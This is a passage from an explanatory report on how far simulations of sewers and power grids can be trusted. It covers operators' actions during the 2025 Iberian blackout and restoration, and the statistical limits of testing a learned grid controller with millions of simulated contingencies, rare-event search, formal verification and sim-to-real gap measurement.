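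Broekhuizen and colleagues ran a related test in Luleå. They calibrated a SWMM model in 14 ways, each using six storms, and tested every version on the same 19 storms from a different year. They scored each simulation with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(simulated − observed)² / Σ(observed − average observed)².

Broekhuizen and colleagues scored flow simulations on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow, and they counted anything above 0.5 as satisfactory. All 14 calibrations scored above 0.5 on the storms used to fit them, but each predicted only 7 to 13 of the 19 test storms satisfactorily.

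All 14 versions of the model failed on the test storm with the highest peak, 53 litres per second, and some overestimated that peak by up to a factor of three. The peak was within the range of the calibration storms, which included peaks of up to 71.7 litres per second, so the failure can't be explained by extrapolation to a higher peak. Many of the other failures occurred in small storms, partly because flow measurements are less reliable at low flow. The study therefore doesn't show that error grows steadily with the size of the storm.

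An earlier experiment bears more directly on extrapolation. According to Broekhuizen and colleagues' summary, Tscheikner-Gratl and colleagues (2016) calibrated a drainage model separately to each of ten storms. Eight of the calibrations succeeded, but none of these predicted more than six of the other storms. Although the fitted models matched recorded storms well, they predicted different volumes of flooding for design storms, the artificial storms that engineers use to size drains.

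Rainfall was a large source of uncertainty in Luleå. The only rain gauge stood about 500 metres outside the catchment, so during calibration Broekhuizen and colleagues multiplied each storm's recorded rain by whatever factor gave the best fit. The factors ranged from 0.48 to 2.92. The highest flow in the calibration data came from a storm in which the gauge recorded only 2.4 millimetres of rain, a figure that calibration roughly doubled. Most likely, a short, intense burst fell mostly on the catchment and largely missed the gauge, although errors in the flow sensor or the model could also explain the mismatch.

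Engineers who simulate a past storm may not know how much rain fell, whereas for a past blackout they usually know most of the lines and plants that tripped. They can use the flow in the sewer to estimate a correction to the rainfall reading afterwards, but a controller deciding whether to open a gate during the storm would have only the uncorrected reading.

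## What do operators do in emergencies and restoration that simulators leave out?

Control-room staff also have to act on readings that no one has had time to correct, and their actions then change the network. Bialek and colleagues describe human operators as particularly important in cascades and particularly difficult to model. They cite poor situational awareness (operators lacking an accurate picture of their own grid) as an important factor in the North American disturbances of 2003 and 2011 and the European one of 2006. They also note that the right actions can stop a large blackout from spreading. A simulator that leaves out operators could therefore make a disturbance look either less or more severe than it would be.

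### Absent, scripted or perfect

Many grid simulations leave out operators. An N-1 check, for example, doesn't model anyone responding to an overload. When engineers replay a blackout, they script the operators' actions. The replay of the 1996 blackout had to include an operator turning down one plant's reactive output, which the engineers could only know about afterwards. OPA, the cascade model fitted to the western grid, instead adjusts generation after each outage as a crew might if it saw everything, made no mistakes and needed no time.

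How a simulator models operators can decide the result. In the triangle of substations, suppose the direct line has failed and the lines through B are carrying 50 MW too much. The relay is set too high to act on this overload, but after ten minutes the hot line will sag into a tree. Disconnecting 50 MW of the town's demand before then would save the rest of its supply. The simulated town always loses power if there are no operators, but never does if the operators are perfect or a script makes them act after five minutes.

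Now suppose real crews take five minutes on average, but their response times follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a crew takes more than ten minutes is

e^(−10/5) = 0.14,

or about one in seven. The script has the right average and still misses every one of these failures. If the crew is also dealing with other alarms and its average rises to ten minutes, the chance of being too late rises to 37%. An engineer who timed crews on quiet days would have no way of knowing this.

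Equipment models can also leave out manual steps. EPRI explains that Spain's combined-cycle gas plants automatically track a voltage target on the grid side of their transformers. At the nuclear plants, a regulator automatically controls the voltage at the generator, but someone has to adjust it by hand to meet the target on the 400 kV side. A simulator that gives both kinds of plant the same automatic control omits the delay from this manual adjustment.

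### The morning of 28 April 2025

The investigations of the Iberian blackout recorded in some detail what operators did before the collapse. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. The count is probably reliable, since EPRI adapted its list from the expert panel's factual report. EPRI's judgement that manual switching was an ineffective way to manage fast voltage changes should be treated with more caution. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and their plants were involved in the events, so they had an interest in drawing attention to the control room.

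Operators mostly switched transmission lines or shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. In one ten-minute period they took 24 actions, or one every 25 seconds on average. They took 17 reactors out of service, returned 5 lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours.

Security software in control rooms typically reruns every five to fifteen minutes, according to EPRI. At one action every 25 seconds, operators would make 12 changes between runs five minutes apart, so they would be reading a list of dangerous contingencies for a grid they had already changed. EPRI accepts that rapid switching can be unavoidable in an emergency, but notes that operators commonly pause between actions to see their effect. Some effects are delayed because transformers on the local networks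 take time to adjust.

Operators were also dealing with oscillations. *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the panel's final report, describes two episodes, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, Gouverneur's (2025) presentation of the panel's factual findings, describes the common protocol that the Spanish and French operators followed. They switched lines in to reduce the impedance between parts of the grid, reduced the flow between Spain and France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power.

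ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) concludes that these measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the operating range. A lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it consumes, so adding lines and reducing the flow on them both raise the voltage. Most conventional plants were already running near their minimum output, so the operators reduced exports by turning down renewable plants. This raised the voltage further because the renewable plants had a fixed power factor.

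Operators had disconnected reactors to support the voltage when it dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 they had about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity connected, and in the last minute the voltage rose too quickly for them to connect the rest by hand. But ENTSO-E finds that connecting reactors had helped to stabilise the voltage until then.

The protocol would have passed a simulation that tested only for damping. UKERC advises other countries to look for unintended effects in their own established procedures as their grids change. This is hard because typical contingency software simulates only physical faults. EPRI suggests widening the list of simulated contingencies, for example by introducing an oscillation to see how the grid responds. Engineers could add operators' actions too, but the list would grow quickly. Ten lines that operators might or might not return to service give 1,024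 combinations, not counting differences in order or timing.

Some important decisions came hours earlier. On the evening of 27 April, a generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run the next day became unavailable. Gouverneur reports that another unit replaced it overnight and that, after running security assessments in the morning, Red Eléctrica concluded it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The staff relied on a calculation, so any error in its assumptions about voltage control would have carried over into their decision.

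Operators aren't an independent check on a simulator. EPRI describes a 2023 blackout in Brazil in which inaccurate models of inverter-based resources left the system operator unaware of certain risks on its grid. One 500 kV line tripped, a cascade followed, and about 30 million people lost power. If engineers train a controller on the same models that feed the control room's displays, the controller and the people supervising it may well miss the same danger.

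Operators may also see a problem and not use the best remedy. In recordings that Endesa gave EPRI of calls between the transmission and distribution control rooms, transmission operators said the south was short of plants able to control voltage. They described the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to bringing in more. The recordings do not show whether they believed they had authority to override it. This evidence comes from one company with a stake in the matter and covers only part of what the operators said that day, but it points to a real gap in simulators. Real operators may hesitate to start a plant because of the cost or doubts about whether the rules allow it, while a simulator lets them start any plant on the list.

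### When operators limit the damage

In December 2016, a line between Spain and France disconnected unexpectedly and oscillations developed. According to EPRI, operators promptly suppressed them by reducing the power transfer between the two countries. A simulator with no operators would have made the event look worse than it was, because it would have left out the reduction that ended the oscillations.

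The Spanish and French operators then used simulations to improve their plan for the next time, including the change to the direct-current link. People and simulators each supplied what the other lacked. But reducing the transfer was also one of the measures that raised the voltage in 2025. An engineer who had learned from 2016 exactly what the operators would do could still have been wrong about the effect in 2025. EPRI observes that in recent large disturbances around the world, established remedies have often failed to work as they used to.

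Operators also improvise to limit harm when they can't prevent a failure. Austin's crews, for example, isolated mains to supply hospitals. Sri Lanka's grid owner improvised after a blackout cut off 22 million people in February 2025, sending staff door to door to collect the event logs of thousands of solar inverters. EPRI reports that the grid owner used the logs to learn why the inverters had tripped and to improve its real-time models.

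### Bringing a grid back

Operators can restore a dead grid from the top down, by drawing power from a neighbour that still has it, or from the bottom up, by black-starting plants and building a small island of supply around each. According to Gouverneur, Spain began with help from France and Morocco and added black starts, while Portugal began with black starts at two plants and later received support from Spain.

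The times in the table come from the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Power Magazine, the trade publication Power Peak Digest, and an account by Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Time, 28 and 29 April | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose supply |
| 12:44 | The first 400 kV line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | The link to Morocco is live again |
| By 13:30 | Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black-start procedures |
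| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants start |
| 18:36 | A line from Spain connects Portugal to the continental grid |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission substations are live |
| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95% of its demand back |

A simple restoration model assigns each black-start plant a start time. In Portugal, the first plant started more than three and a half hours after the collapse, and the second more than an hour after that. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some black-start units failed to start at all. In Spain, several attempts to rebuild the grid from the bottom up failed, including those in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring ones.

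A fairly small chance of failure matters when a plan needs several plants. Suppose a country has three restoration areas with one black-start plant in each. If each plant starts 90% of the time, all three areas start only 73% of the time. A second plant in each area raises this to 97%, but only if failures are independent. A telephone failure that delays every plant would undo much of that benefit. The plants also depend on equipment that rarely runs. Backup fuel systems rarely run either, and they mostly failed on ERCOT's grid during the 2021 freeze.

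Once a plant is running, operators connect it to lines leading to other plants and to customers. A model may treat this as a switch that closes at a set time. But a long line with nothing drawing power at the far end produces a lot of reactive power, and a small island has little ability to absorb it. The rise in voltage is roughly

voltage rise = *Q* / *S*,

as a fraction of the normal voltage, where *Q* is the line's reactive power and *S* is the short-circuit power, a measure of how firmly the connected machines hold the voltage. If a 400 kV line produces 120 MVAr and *S* is 12,000, as it might be on a healthy grid, the voltage rises by 1%. On an island where *S* is 1,200, it rises by 10%, to 440 kV, which is enough to trip equipment.

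A steady-state simulator can calculate this correctly if its input describes the right island, including which machines are running and whether a crew has already connected a reactor. Power Peak Digest reports that certain lines tripped repeatedly during the Iberian restoration. A model that allows one attempt per line would leave out the repeated attempts and the time they took.

After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in blocks, and each block often draws more power than it did before the outage. Suppose 3,000 homes each have a 3-kilowatt water heater that normally runs a third of the time. About 1,000 heaters are on at any moment, drawing 3 MW. After a long blackout all the tanks are cold, so all 3,000 heaters switch on at once and draw 9 MW. Engineers call this cold load pickup. Rooftop solar can have a similar effect after dark. If a district uses 10 MW at noon and its panels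 supply 4 MW, it draws 6 MW from the grid, but in the evening it needs all 10 MW from the grid for the same consumption.

On a large grid an extra few megawatts hardly matter. But take an island with 200 MW of machines whose rotation stores five seconds' worth of full output, as in the first section's example. If operators reconnect a block that they expect to draw 10 MW, the frequency initially falls at

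50 × 10 / (2 × 5 × 200) = 0.25 hertz per second,

the same rate as when the 10,000 MW grid lost a 500 MW plant. If the block draws 20 MW, the rate is 0.5 hertz per second, and the governors have half as long to respond before automatic protection disconnects customers again.

In daylight, rooftop solar can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the 10 MW district has rooftop solar that can produce 15 MW, and all of it reconnects a few minutes after the supply returns. The island first gains 10 MW of load and then suddenly loses 15. Its frequency rises at about 0.38 hertz per second, and machines already near their minimum output can't reduce it much. Power Magazine reports that renewable generation outside the operators' control made it difficult to keep islands stable in Iberia, and that operators couldn't see enough of what small plants were doing. The panel recommended clear rules for reconnecting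 small plants, because connecting lines with a lot of solar too early can make a fragile island collapse.

Finally, operators have to join the islands. Before they close the connecting switch, the two voltages must be nearly equal and almost in step. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the islands drift through a full cycle relative to each other every ten seconds, and they are within 10 degrees of alignment for only about half a second of that time. Automatic equipment can choose the moment, but it can't stop someone in one island from reconnecting a block of load just beforehand and changing the frequency.

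A model may assume that the two control rooms agree on who does what. In practice, one operator has to take charge of the frequency, a role the panel calls the frequency master. Otherwise, if an island is 50 MW short, two plants might each raise their output by 50 MW and leave it with 50 MW too much. To prevent this, the operators have to talk by telephone. According to Power Magazine, voice systems failed at distribution companies and generators during the Iberian restoration but kept working at the transmission operators, so a transmission operator may have been unable to reach the others.

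Small communication delays can add up to hours. Suppose a restoration path needs 40 switching steps and each requires a two-minute call. The calls then take 80 minutes in all. If one call in three fails at first and takes another ten minutes, the total rises to about 213 minutes. A simulation of flows and voltages would not show this difference, because the physics of the path is the same in both cases.

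heise online reports that the grid's recovery, which took up to 16 hours in some places, was still considered a masterstroke for an outage of that scale. European rules require restoration plans backed by simulations and tests, so the recovery is some evidence that the planning was useful. But the operators could depart from those plans, and when the bottom-up attempts failed, they supplied those regions another way. A simulator that had predicted every attempt would succeed could have contributed to the same overall recovery, because the operators corrected for the plan's errors.

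### Drills and automation

Engineers could fill part of this gap by watching operators in drills. A few dozen timed exercises would give a much better estimate of response times than assuming that everyone acts immediately, and could also reveal misunderstandings between companies before a real blackout. The panel recommended joint restoration training at least every three years for transmission and distribution operators and key grid users, covering frequency control, load pickup and joining islands. It also recommended at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public telecommunications.

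However, drills in a training simulator share the simulator's limits. EPRI reports that some European operators rely entirely on on-the-job training, while others may use training simulators that can't reproduce the dynamics of modern grids. Europe, unlike North America, has no common standard for certifying operators. The nuclear industry has international standards for the accuracy of its training simulators. An operator who practises on an inaccurate simulator may learn to expect the wrong response, much as a learned controller would. Data from such a drill could then show how quickly people act but not whether their actions would work.

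Tests on real equipment avoid that problem. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, and Digital Substation, a trade site, says plants should also repeat them after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection. These tests would catch many faults, but measuring a plant's reliability with them would be slow. A plant that starts only 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing three tests in a row, and those three tests would take several years.

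Automation is a better solution than training for the fastest events. Training could not have made operators fast enough to connect the remaining reactors in time on 28 April, and the panel recommended controlling them automatically. EPRI also calls automatic schemes effective and notes that Spain had not deployed them widely. Automation is also easier to simulate, because engineers can copy an automatic rule into a model exactly, which they can't do with a tired operator's judgement.

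Automation removes the delay, but its design can still contain errors. Power Magazine reports that automatic load shedding in both countries worked as designed in April 2025, but its designers had planned mainly for falling frequency, not rising voltage. The relays that disconnected power plants were also automatic, and many had unsuitable settings. People had chosen those settings months or years earlier, so the human error occurred during design rather than in the control room. A simulator can at least include errors of this kind if someone checks for them. Automation helps less in restoration, because people still have to repair a black-start unit that won't start or decide what to do when a plan fails.

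### A controller among operators

Unless a grid becomes fully automatic, a learned controller will have to work alongside people. Its training may have contained none of their actions. Suppose the voltage is 425 kV and the target is 415. In each round the controller corrects a fraction *a* of the error, and the operators, who see the same reading, independently correct a fraction *b*. If their effects simply add up, then

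new error = (1 − *a* − *b*) × old error.

In a simulator without operators, *b* = 0 and the best choice is *a* = 1, so training rewards the controller for connecting enough reactors to remove the whole 10 kV error in one round. On the real grid, *b* = 1 if operators also correct the whole error. Together, the controller and operators lower the voltage by 20 kV, to 405. Both then respond to the low voltage by disconnecting reactors, which returns it to 425. The error never shrinks, although either the controller or the operators would have removed it alone.

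A more cautious controller with *a* = 0.5 would do worse in that training because it would leave half the error after each round. With the same operators, though, it would change an error of 10 kV to −5 kV, then to 2.5 kV, and so on. Choosing a controller by its training results would therefore have ruled out the one that works better alongside operators.

Real operators would probably notice the conflict within a round or two and leave the reactors to the controller. Engineers can also train the controller for this conflict by adding simulated operators whose *b* varies at random. If *b* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then *a* = 0.5 gives the smallest average squared error after one round. This improvement is easy to make and doesn't require a detailed theory of how operators think.

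It works here because the example allows operators only one kind of action. The Iberian operators also returned lines to service and reduced exports, which affected the voltage in different ways. They also spoke by telephone about the shortage of voltage control. A controller that receives only grid measurements has no access to these calls, so if two control rooms agree to start a plant in twenty minutes, it will continue to act as if no plant were about to start.

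## What do a million simulated contingencies prove?

Engineers with enough computers can run a controller through a million simulated cases, and they can easily add random faults, weather, demand and operator responses. If the controller never causes a blackout, how strongly that supports its safety depends on how the engineers picked the cases and how closely the simulator matches the real network in them. The result can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

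### Zero failures in a million runs

Suppose each run is an independent case, drawn at random from a fixed population of conditions, and the controller fails in a fraction *p* of that population. The chance that *n* runs contain no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

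If a controller handles a million simulated contingencies without a failure, its failure rate in the simulator is below about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in a million runs would be less than 5%.

An upper bound of three failures per million cases is less reassuring for a controller that acts often. If each case stands for one decision and the controller makes one every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 decisions a year. It could then fail about once every three years without exceeding the bound.

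The population of conditions sampled matters even more. Suppose the engineers sampled conditions as they occur in ordinary years, and only 100 of the million clean runs were extreme. The bound for extreme conditions then comes from those 100 runs alone, and it is about 3%.

The two bounds are consistent, because a 3% failure rate in extreme conditions, which made up one in 10,000 sampled cases, gives 3 failures in a million overall. But if the real grid enters extreme conditions ten times as often as the sample did, the overall rate could be 30 in a million.

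Engineers can fix this by simulating a million extreme cases. But if they retrain the controller after a failure, they need to test it on fresh cases. Suppose the first million runs turn up 20 failures, and the retrained controller passes the same million cases. The bound does not apply to this result, because the engineers adjusted the controller until it passed those particular cases.

### How much of the network a million cases cover

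A network of 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs of components that could fail together, and about 167 billion triples. A million cases cover 2% of the pairs or 0.0006% of the triples, for a single pattern of demand and generation. At one second per case, a thousand processors would simulate all the pairs in 14 hours, but the triples would take more than five years. *A "Random Chemistry" Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure* (Eppstein and Hines, 2012) describes simulating every triple on a network of this size as computationally infeasible.

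The zero-failure bound limits the fraction of combinations that are dangerous, but their number can still be large. If a million random pairs all prove harmless, the network may still have 150 dangerous pairs, and the same result for triples may leave 500,000 dangerous ones.

*Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues, 2019) studied an artificial grid laid out over the western United States, with 12,706 lines and transformers. Of the 80,714,865 pairs of these components, 564 caused a blackout when they failed together, defined as a loss of at least 5% of the grid's load. The paper estimates that 200,000 to 290,000 triples also caused a blackout even though no pair within them did so by itself. A simulation of a million random pairs would find about seven of the 564, and a simulation of a million random triples would have about a 50% chance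 of finding none of the dangerous triples.

This arithmetic treats every combination as equally likely, but a storm or earthquake is more likely to take out lines that are close together, and the lines in the dangerous pairs were closer together than those in harmless pairs. When Clarfeld and colleagues made nearby outages correlated, the risk of a cascading blackout rose by up to 4.6 times on the western grid and 5.8 times on a model of the Polish grid. The share of the western risk that came from triples rose from 3–5% to 16–24%. The multipliers are only illustrative, because the researchers gave every line the same outage rate and had to invent a map for the Polish grid. Still, an engineer who samples pairs uniformly will probably underestimate how often the dangerous ones occur.

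### Why similar cases count for less

The zero-failure bound also assumes independent cases, but simulated contingencies often resemble one another. Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*, note that most sets of outages that contain a dangerous set also start a cascade. If losing lines 1 and 2 blacks out the grid, losing lines 1, 2 and 3 usually does too. On the western grid, a million random triples would include about 21 that contain one of the 564 dangerous pairs. A check of the pairs would already have found the cause of those 21 failures.

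Harmless results repeat in the same way. In the Polish model, Eppstein and Hines found 336 dangerous pairs, made up of only 192 of the 2,896 lines and transformers. One line appeared in a third of the pairs. More than 99% of all possible pairs therefore include at least one component that was never dangerous when paired with any other. Another hundred thousand runs with such components would mostly confirm that they don't matter much.

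Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this. If *n* runs come in groups of *m* similar cases, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose an engineer makes a million cases by taking 1,000 recorded days and varying each one 1,000 times. If all the variations of a day always turn out the same way, *ρ* = 1, there are really only 1,000 cases, and the bound is 0.3% instead of 3 in a million. With *ρ* = 0.1 the runs are worth about 9,900 independent cases, and the bound is about 0.03%. That is a hundred times weaker than the number of runs suggests, even though the correlation is mild.

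### The failures a simulator misses

Everything so far concerns sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from running too few simulated cases. More runs reduce it, but they leave model error unchanged. A simple inequality shows how the two combine. Call it a missed failure when the simulator passes a case that the real system would fail. Every real failure is either one that the simulator also shows or one that it misses, so

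chance of real failure ≤ chance of simulated failure + chance of a missed failure.

A million independent runs in extreme conditions with no failures put the chance of a simulated failure below 3 in a million. Only comparisons with real events can bound the chance of a real failure that the simulator misses. If there have been ten comparable events and the simulator got every outcome right, the same formula with *n* = 10 gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The bound on real failures in extreme conditions is the sum of the two, which is still about 26% and would remain so even after a billion runs.

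Each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in the pair has to use 97.5% for each, and then ten events give a bound of 31%.

The table shows how many matching events it would take to do better. The last column uses North America's rate of about 13 blackouts a year above 300 MW.

| Real events, all matching the simulator | Upper bound on missed failures | Time to collect them at 13 a year |
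|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 9 months |
| 29 | 10% | 2 years |
| 59 | 5% | 4.5 years |
| 299 | 1% | 23 years |

The times are very optimistic. They depend on every blackout leaving complete recordings, one simulator covering the whole continent, and nobody replacing any equipment for 23 years. The engineers would also have to leave the model unchanged before each comparison, and even then a match under the existing operators would be little evidence about a new controller.

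The 26% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and engineers can reasonably use their prior knowledge of physics to reach a much lower figure. Suppose an engineer starts out believing that the simulator misses about 5% of failures, as firmly as if she had counted one miss in 20 earlier cases. Ten matching events make that one in 30, so she now expects it to miss 3.3%. But she had most of her confidence before the ten events, and the million runs had no effect on it. If her starting figure came from ordinary days, it may be much too low for an emergency.

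Training a controller in a simulator can also make it more likely to have failures the simulator misses than a rule chosen without the simulator. Suppose engineers try 1,000 control rules in a simulator, and only ten would be safe on the real grid. If all ten safe rules pass, along with 1% of the 990 unsafe ones, then about 20 rules pass and half of them are unsafe. Training effectively tries a very large number of rules and keeps the ones that score well, including any that do so only because of an error in the simulator.

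### Searching for rare failures

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, and engineers have much better methods. One is importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur, then gives each a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling.

In *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017) used a version of importance sampling to estimate the chance that a grid model exceeds at least one of thousands of limits. Their method picks a limit at random, draws a case that exceeds it, and counts how many limits that case exceeds in total. The case's weight is 1 divided by that count. For example, suppose two limits each have a one in a million chance of being exceeded. Adding these chances gives 2 in a million, which counts any overlap twice. If 80% of the sampled cases exceed one limit and 20% exceed both,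 their weights are 1 and ½, and the average weight is 0.9. Multiplying 2 in a million by 0.9 gives a 1.8 in a million chance that at least one limit is exceeded.

Owen and colleagues estimated a probability below 10⁻²² to within about 0.24% using only 10,000 samples. Plain random sampling would need more than 10²⁷ runs for the same precision. But the estimate depends on their assumption that the conditions follow a particular bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. For a single limit with an exceedance probability of 10⁻²², if the true spread were 10% wider than assumed, the probability would be about 4,000 times higher. The method nearly eliminates sampling error but leaves a far larger model error. To reduce that error, engineers would need records of how conditions really vary, and no record is long enough to cover events this rare.

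Adaptive methods use the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones. An engineer might run a thousand cases, keep the fifty that came closest to a blackout, and sample the next thousand from similar cases. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes such methods as efficient under suitable conditions, along with related ones that search for the most probable path to an extreme outcome.

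The Random Chemistry method of Eppstein and Hines starts by disconnecting 80 random lines at once, which usually blacks out the simulated grid. It tries random halves of that set until it finds 40 lines that still cause a blackout, and keeps halving in this way until five lines remain. Then it removes lines from the set one by one until every remaining line is necessary for the blackout. On the Polish model, this took about 150 simulations per dangerous pair, while random search would need about 12,500. For triples, it took about 250 instead of 150,000.

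A search like this produces a list of failures, but estimating a failure rate from that list is harder. Eppstein and Hines later found, with Clarfeld and other colleagues, that their method systematically under-sampled triples containing the most dangerous pairs of lines, rather than sampling the dangerous sets evenly as they had thought. The group corrected for this with a formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If a search finds 400 triples exactly once and 100 exactly twice, the formula gives an estimate of at least 400² / (2 × 100) = 800 triples not yet found.

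Rare-event search needs no measurements, and it reduces the chance that a simulated failure goes unnoticed. It doesn't reduce the failures that the simulator misses, because it can only find blackouts the simulator can produce. Eppstein and Hines used the linear power-flow approximation, which doesn't model voltage collapse, so their search could not have found one.

Their count of 336 dangerous pairs also depends heavily on modelling choices. Clarfeld and colleagues counted 540 on the same Polish grid. Both counts are practically complete, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. The two studies adjusted the grid's line limits differently, and one defined a blackout by lost load while the other used how much of the network had split off.

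### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification works out what a controller could do for every voltage reading in a range, rather than running it on one reading at a time. Suppose a controller orders 2 × max(0, *v* − 415) units of correction when the voltage is *v* kilovolts. Two short calculations cover the infinitely many possible readings between 410 and 420: max(0, *v* − 415) is between 0 and 5, so the order is between 0 and 10 units. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a tool that does this for neural networks, argues that safety-critical controllers need guarantees that testing alone can't provide.

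A proof that covers the whole range of conditions rules out any simulated failure of the property it proves, but such proofs are hard to scale. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that exact methods are typically limited to moderately sized neural networks with linear constraints, which rules out realistic grid models. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal verification for small power systems but only empirical checks for medium ones, because the computation required rises so steeply. It argues that rigorous guarantees on enough small systems, together with those checks, make a guarantee on the medium ones almost assured. This extrapolation may be sensible, but it does not prove the guarantee for medium systems.

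A proof about the controlled grid applies only to the equations that describe it. If those equations have a relay acting at 320 MW and the real relay acts at 280 MW, the town loses power even though the proof is correct. Although computing the proof takes no real data, trusting it requires the same measurements as trusting a simulation.

Engineers can prove some useful properties of a controller without relying on the grid model. For example, they might prove that it never disconnects more than 50 MW at once, whatever readings it receives. The same software runs on the real grid, so this guarantee holds there too, even in conditions nobody simulated. It limits how much a wrong action can disconnect at once, but it doesn't show that disconnecting 50 MW is the right action.

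### Several models, or a margin for error

Engineers can also try to reduce missed failures directly, for example by requiring a controller to pass in an ensemble, a set of models that differ where knowledge is uncertain. If the relay setting could be anything from 260 to 340 MW, the ensemble includes models across that range. If a controller is safe in all of them, its safety doesn't depend on the exact setting.

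An ensemble of models works well for errors that the models don't share. Suppose each of five models wrongly passes 10% of dangerous cases. If their errors are independent, all five wrongly pass only one dangerous case in 100,000. If half of each model's errors come from something that all five leave out, all five wrongly pass at least 5% of dangerous cases. Before July 2024, an ensemble of grid models with a thousand different settings would probably not have included a data centre that counts voltage dips. To build a good ensemble, engineers need field data on the plausible range of each setting, such as NERC's comparison of solar and battery plants with their models. They also need to find out about missing mechanisms, usually from real disturbances.

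A conservative margin is simpler. If the simulator's flow errors have a standard deviation of 2% of the relay setting, as in the earlier example, a controller that keeps every line below 90% of its setting can tolerate errors of up to five standard deviations. The chance of an accidental trip on a line at 90% is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation in an emergency is really 5%, the chance is 1 in 44. So the engineer needs measurements from emergencies, or at least from severe disturbances, to know whether the margin is big enough. Overestimating the errors wastes capacity, because a 10% margin on a 3,000 MW corridor gives up 300 MW in every hour of heavy demand.

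A margin also has to be measured on the right quantity. A comfortable margin on the 400 kV grid's voltage would not have kept the plants near Granada from tripping in April 2025, because their relays measured a different voltage.

### Measuring the gap

Robotics researchers have developed ways to set the margin from data. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) repeatedly sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its final position with the one a simple model predicted. They took the largest error as the gap between simulation and reality. By the zero-failure formula, 600 measurements on a wheeled robot gave 95% confidence that the gap covered at least 99.5% of errors. On a four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave the same confidence that it covered at least 97%.

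They then added random disturbances of up to that size to the model and looked for a controller that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 reported runs on the real wheeled robot and all ten on the real four-legged one. Ten successful runs alone would establish only that the failure rate was below 26%, at the same confidence level, so most of the assurance comes from measuring the gap first.

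The guarantee applies to one step at a time. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, about 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one such step. A single large error doesn't necessarily cause a crash, and the robots evidently handled such errors, but errors have more chances to occur in a long emergency.

This method reduces missed failures, and its data requirement is clear. It needs independent real measurements from the states where the controller will operate. Researchers can collect these from a robot at 600 random positions in an afternoon, but no one can put a national grid into 600 random emergencies, so for extreme conditions the method faces the same shortage of events shown in the table above. It is more promising for single pieces of equipment, such as an inverter, which can go through 600 voltage dips in a laboratory without anyone losing power.

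*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lets the gap vary with the system's state and the action taken. This is an improvement because a controller can then act aggressively where the model is accurate and cautiously where it isn't. But the paper measures the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, which it assumes closely approximates reality. Its certificate therefore requires no real measurements and doesn't reduce the failures that the detailed simulator misses.

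Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller based on an earlier method, which assumed that the simulator contained no randomness. In 1,000 runs in a simulator with realistic noise, the simulated robot collided with obstacles 44 times. The new method allows for noise, but it assumes that a small change in the system's state never produces a sudden jump in what happens next. In a power grid, a relay produces such a jump when it trips a line.

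### Why a simulator can't be proven true

None of these methods gets rid of the need for real data, and there is a well-known argument that nothing could. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, hold that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics in which every assumption is explicit. A model of a natural system is open. It needs inputs that nobody knows completely, and the measurements that modellers compare it with rest on assumptions of their own. (They use "verification" to mean proving a model true, which is much stronger than checking that a program solves its equations.)

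Agreement with observations doesn't prove that a model is true, because a false model can also make correct predictions. Two errors may cancel out, like the half-shut valve and the excessive pipe roughness in the first section, and often no one can tell. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only to some degree. More observations, and more varied ones, confirm it better.

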